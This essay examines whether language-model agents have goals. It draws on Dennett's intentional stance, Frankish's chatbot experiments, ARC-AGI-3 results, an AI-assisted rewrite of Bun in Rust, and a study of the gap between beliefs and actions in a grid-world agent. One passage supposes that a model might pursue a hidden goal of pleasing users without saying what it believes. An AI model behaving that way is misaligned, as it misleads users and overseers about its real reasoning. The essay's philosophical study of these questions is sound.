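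Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on existing text might not encourage much planning. If a network gives "an" too low a probability in pre-training, the text supplies "an" anyway, and the network can then easily predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a network that has written "a" must continue from "a", so this training should reward planning more. If so, planning would result from learning to act, though planning in one output doesn't prove that the network is acting.

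### When a system has goals

An agent may work for days, much longer than it takes to write a two-line couplet. According to interpretationism, the view on which Keeling and Street's argument about characters depends, such a system has goals if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that very simple creatures may meet this condition, and that meeting it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

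Dennett's version emphasises prediction. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains it with three ways of predicting what a system will do. One can calculate what its physical parts will do, assume it will do what its designers built it to do, or assume it will do what is rational given its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last the intentional stance. It is worth taking only if it predicts something the other two can't feasibly predict, and one should attribute no more beliefs and desires than the predictions need. A thermostat may count as wanting to keep something at a certain level, but not as having beliefs about rooms or boilers, because it can't tell those apart from other things.

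One way to apply the test is to remove the reason for an action. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives an example in which a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If the user then says an ambulance is already on its way, and the model changes its advice, the model had intended to get the user to call one. This test has the same gap as the causal definition of an agent, because a nurse in a story would also change the advice, so a network that continued the story would pass.

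### What a chatbot wants

Frankish applied the intentional stance to ChatGPT in an informal experiment. He asked it where the novelist Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome on the wedding day, where the bride was, and which town a fan called Sally should visit to see the place where her favourite author was married. It answered all of these consistently with a wedding in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish argues that one could have predicted the answers only by attributing to it the belief that Balzac was married there. (In another trial, it placed the wedding in Paris.)

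He finds no similar reason to attribute many desires to a chatbot. On his reading of Dennett, a system has the desires it ought to have given its needs, and informing or comforting people would not meet any need a chatbot has. He proposes that its only goal is to play the "chat game" by producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On this view, a chatbot is like a chess computer that wants only to play chess.

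Frankish also considers whether a chatbot's goal could be to predict the next word. He allows that one could interpret a chatbot this way, but doubts that doing so would be useful. To predict its answers about Balzac, one would have to attribute to it detailed beliefs about which words tend to follow which, and this would be no better than describing how the system was designed.

The proposal also doesn't specify which next word the chatbot is trying to predict. In a conversation, there is no next word until the software picks one. A system whose goal was to predict the software's picks would do best by making them predictable, for example by repeating one word forever, which chatbots don't do. If the goal is instead to predict what would follow in some collection of documents, the proposal amounts to the predictive sense of continuation and fits a base model well but an assistant less well.

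*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that models are next-token predictors but denies that they are only that. One could equally say that a network only crunches numbers, but people prefer to call it a predictor because that reflects what its developers trained it to do. The essay argues that the same kind of reason supports describing models in terms that go a little beyond prediction. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case, since developers then train a network to solve problems, and this justifies mentioning the problems as well as the tokens.

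Frankish's proposal is out of date in one respect. He says that people have richer desires than chatbots because what people say is connected with much else that they do. In 2024, a typical chatbot only wrote replies. But an agent that edits files, runs a program and edits the files again when the program fails has other behaviour, which the rules of polite conversation don't predict. Frankish could extend the game to cover whatever a user asks for, but the single goal would then explain little without the more specific goals that serve it.

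### The case from agents

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say that agents provide striking new evidence. A coding agent divides a task into parts, writes code across several files, runs tests and tries something else when a plan fails. It often writes its plan as a list and then follows it. Someone who takes the intentional stance would naturally say that it has beliefs about the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its current plan.

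They reject the objection that a system can't do enough to have goals if it only produces text. People do a great deal through text, and nobody would deny beliefs and desires to a person whose whole life took place in writing. They also describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had first played the one who accepts or rejects.

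They still regard the question as open, for several reasons:

- Users set an agent's goals.
- Each session starts without memories of earlier ones.
- An agent's behaviour comes from a patchwork of pre-training, fine-tuning, developers' instructions and users' instructions, with no clear ranking among them.
- Small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

The objection that users set the goals seems the least serious of these. An employee who takes on a task from a manager has a goal, and the interpretationist test concerns what a system does, not where its goals came from. The lack of memory limits how long a goal can last, but a session may be long enough for a large task.

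Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, and suggest two replies. Each session might be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Or all the sessions might share a deeper goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model might not always say what it believes. The first reply is easier to test, because it predicts that behaviour will be stable within a session. To test the second, researchers would need to specify what pleases users before looking at the behaviour, because otherwise the reply could explain any output.

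### Finding a goal by acting

A user's instructions resemble the opening of many documents in which someone then carries out a task. An agent's behaviour is harder to treat as a continuation when nobody has stated the goal and no document describes the setting. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test with these conditions. Its unfamiliar environments are like small video games without instructions. The player has to work out what counts as winning by trying things and seeing what changes, and then win.

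When the test came out, people could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

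The scores from March show that a model could converse and follow instructions well without being able to find a goal for itself. The scores from November are hard to explain as continuation in the predictive sense, because that explanation requires documents in which people successfully play these games, and none exist for a new game. The assumption that the best models will find out how to win and then do it now predicts their behaviour fairly well, so they pass the interpretationist test in these settings.

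Developers may have trained their models on similar games since March, which would make the games more familiar than they seem. People have also written a great deal about exploring strange places and testing guesses. A network might have learned from this how a curious, competent person behaves, and play as such a character. The character would then have the goal, and its moves would still depend on what happened in the game.

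### A task of eleven days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. Claude did the work in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Small errors would ruin such a task if nothing corrected them. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 steps and gets each one right with probability 0.999. Its chance of making no mistakes is

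$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

If the agent notices and repairs 99% of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left rises to about 90%. Its accuracy at each step is the same in both cases, but when it repairs mistakes, the results of its earlier steps affect what it does next.

Translating a program into another language is well suited to this, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a compiler and tests can check the work. Success over so many steps fits a system that keeps adjusting its actions until it reaches a result. It fits poorly with a system that only continues the text in the same style, because such a system would tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. But this is one project, and the engineer may have provided some of the corrections. It also doesn't show that Claude would have kept to the goal without supervision.

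### When actions don't follow beliefs

The intentional stance assumes that a system's actions make sense given its beliefs and desires. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) measures how far this holds for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. The model had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, with no record of its earlier moves, and reasoned before choosing a direction.

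Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred how much it valued each state from the moves it tended to make. The belief–action gap is the expected value the model gives up by not making the best move according to its own beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

Here $a$ is the move it made, $V$ is the value of the state a move leads to, and the averages are over the states it might be in.

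Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the key is to the right and a 20% chance that it is to the left, and that getting the key is worth 1. Going right has an expected value of 0.8 and going left 0.2, so the agent loses 0.6 in expected value by going left. It loses another 0.2 because of its uncertainty, since an agent that knew where the key was could always get the full 1.

The researchers compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced it to choose at once:

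| Average over 3,194 decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the estimated beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, although the probes decoded those beliefs less precisely afterwards. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but moved into it anyway.

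The model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the model eventually stated a decision, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the statement. Changes of preference seldom followed a correction of the facts, since only 14 of 682 came with any change in whether the model's reports about its current state were correct.

The reasoning text nevertheless strongly affected the move. When the researchers added part of the reasoning from one decision to the prompt for another, the model gave the move from the added reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it would otherwise have made only 0.13 to 0.17. They also tried adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's choice when the model's confidence was below 0.7, and changed it 62.5% of the time when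 confidence was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice 9.6% of the time.

These results look like continuation, since the model follows reasoning to its conclusion even when the reasoning belongs to a different situation. But a person who trusted their notes would also follow a page someone had swapped, and an agent that ignored its own reasoning would be a poor one. The cases where the model walked into a wall it had just reported are clearer evidence against attributing a goal to it.

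The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values. Those values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in held-out states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values. The experiment also used a much weaker model than those that do well on ARC-AGI-3.

### The network or the loop

An agent consists of a network and a software loop that runs the network's commands and returns the results. The loop may also save notes or delete old text. The goals could belong to the network, to the loop, or only to the two together.

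The network can't pursue a goal over time by itself, because its only record of what happened is the context that the loop gives it. Some critics argue that a system that uses the same amount of computation for every token can't do principled reasoning by itself. Long plans therefore seem to need written steps, such as the lists that coding agents make, and the loop keeps those steps available.

The loop alone does nothing useful either. If the network produced random tokens, the loop would run meaningless commands. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that both parts matter. If the standard set-up stayed roughly the same from March to November, most of the gain in scores under it came from the networks. But changing only the set-up raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 percentage points.

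Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about what a system represents mainly concern the network, while questions about what it tends to do mainly concern the chatbot that developers build from the network. If the agent is a thread, as Chalmers holds, then one agent moved Bun to Rust if Claude worked in a single session, and several did if it worked in separate sessions.

Some goals are easier to attribute than others. The goal of moving Bun to Rust came from the context. If someone had deleted every mention of it, the same network would have shown no sign of pursuing it, and a different capable network could have continued the work from the same files and notes. That goal is best attributed to the network and the loop together. By contrast, post-training built a tendency to refuse dangerous requests into the weights, so it appears in conversations that share no memory and remains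 with the network in any loop.

Saved notes make it harder to tell how long an agent lasts. If software stores a goal in a file and every new session begins by reading that file, the goal can outlast any conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein's objection that agents start each session with a blank slate wouldn't apply to such a system. Its goal would also be unusually easy to change, since anyone who could edit the file could replace the goal.
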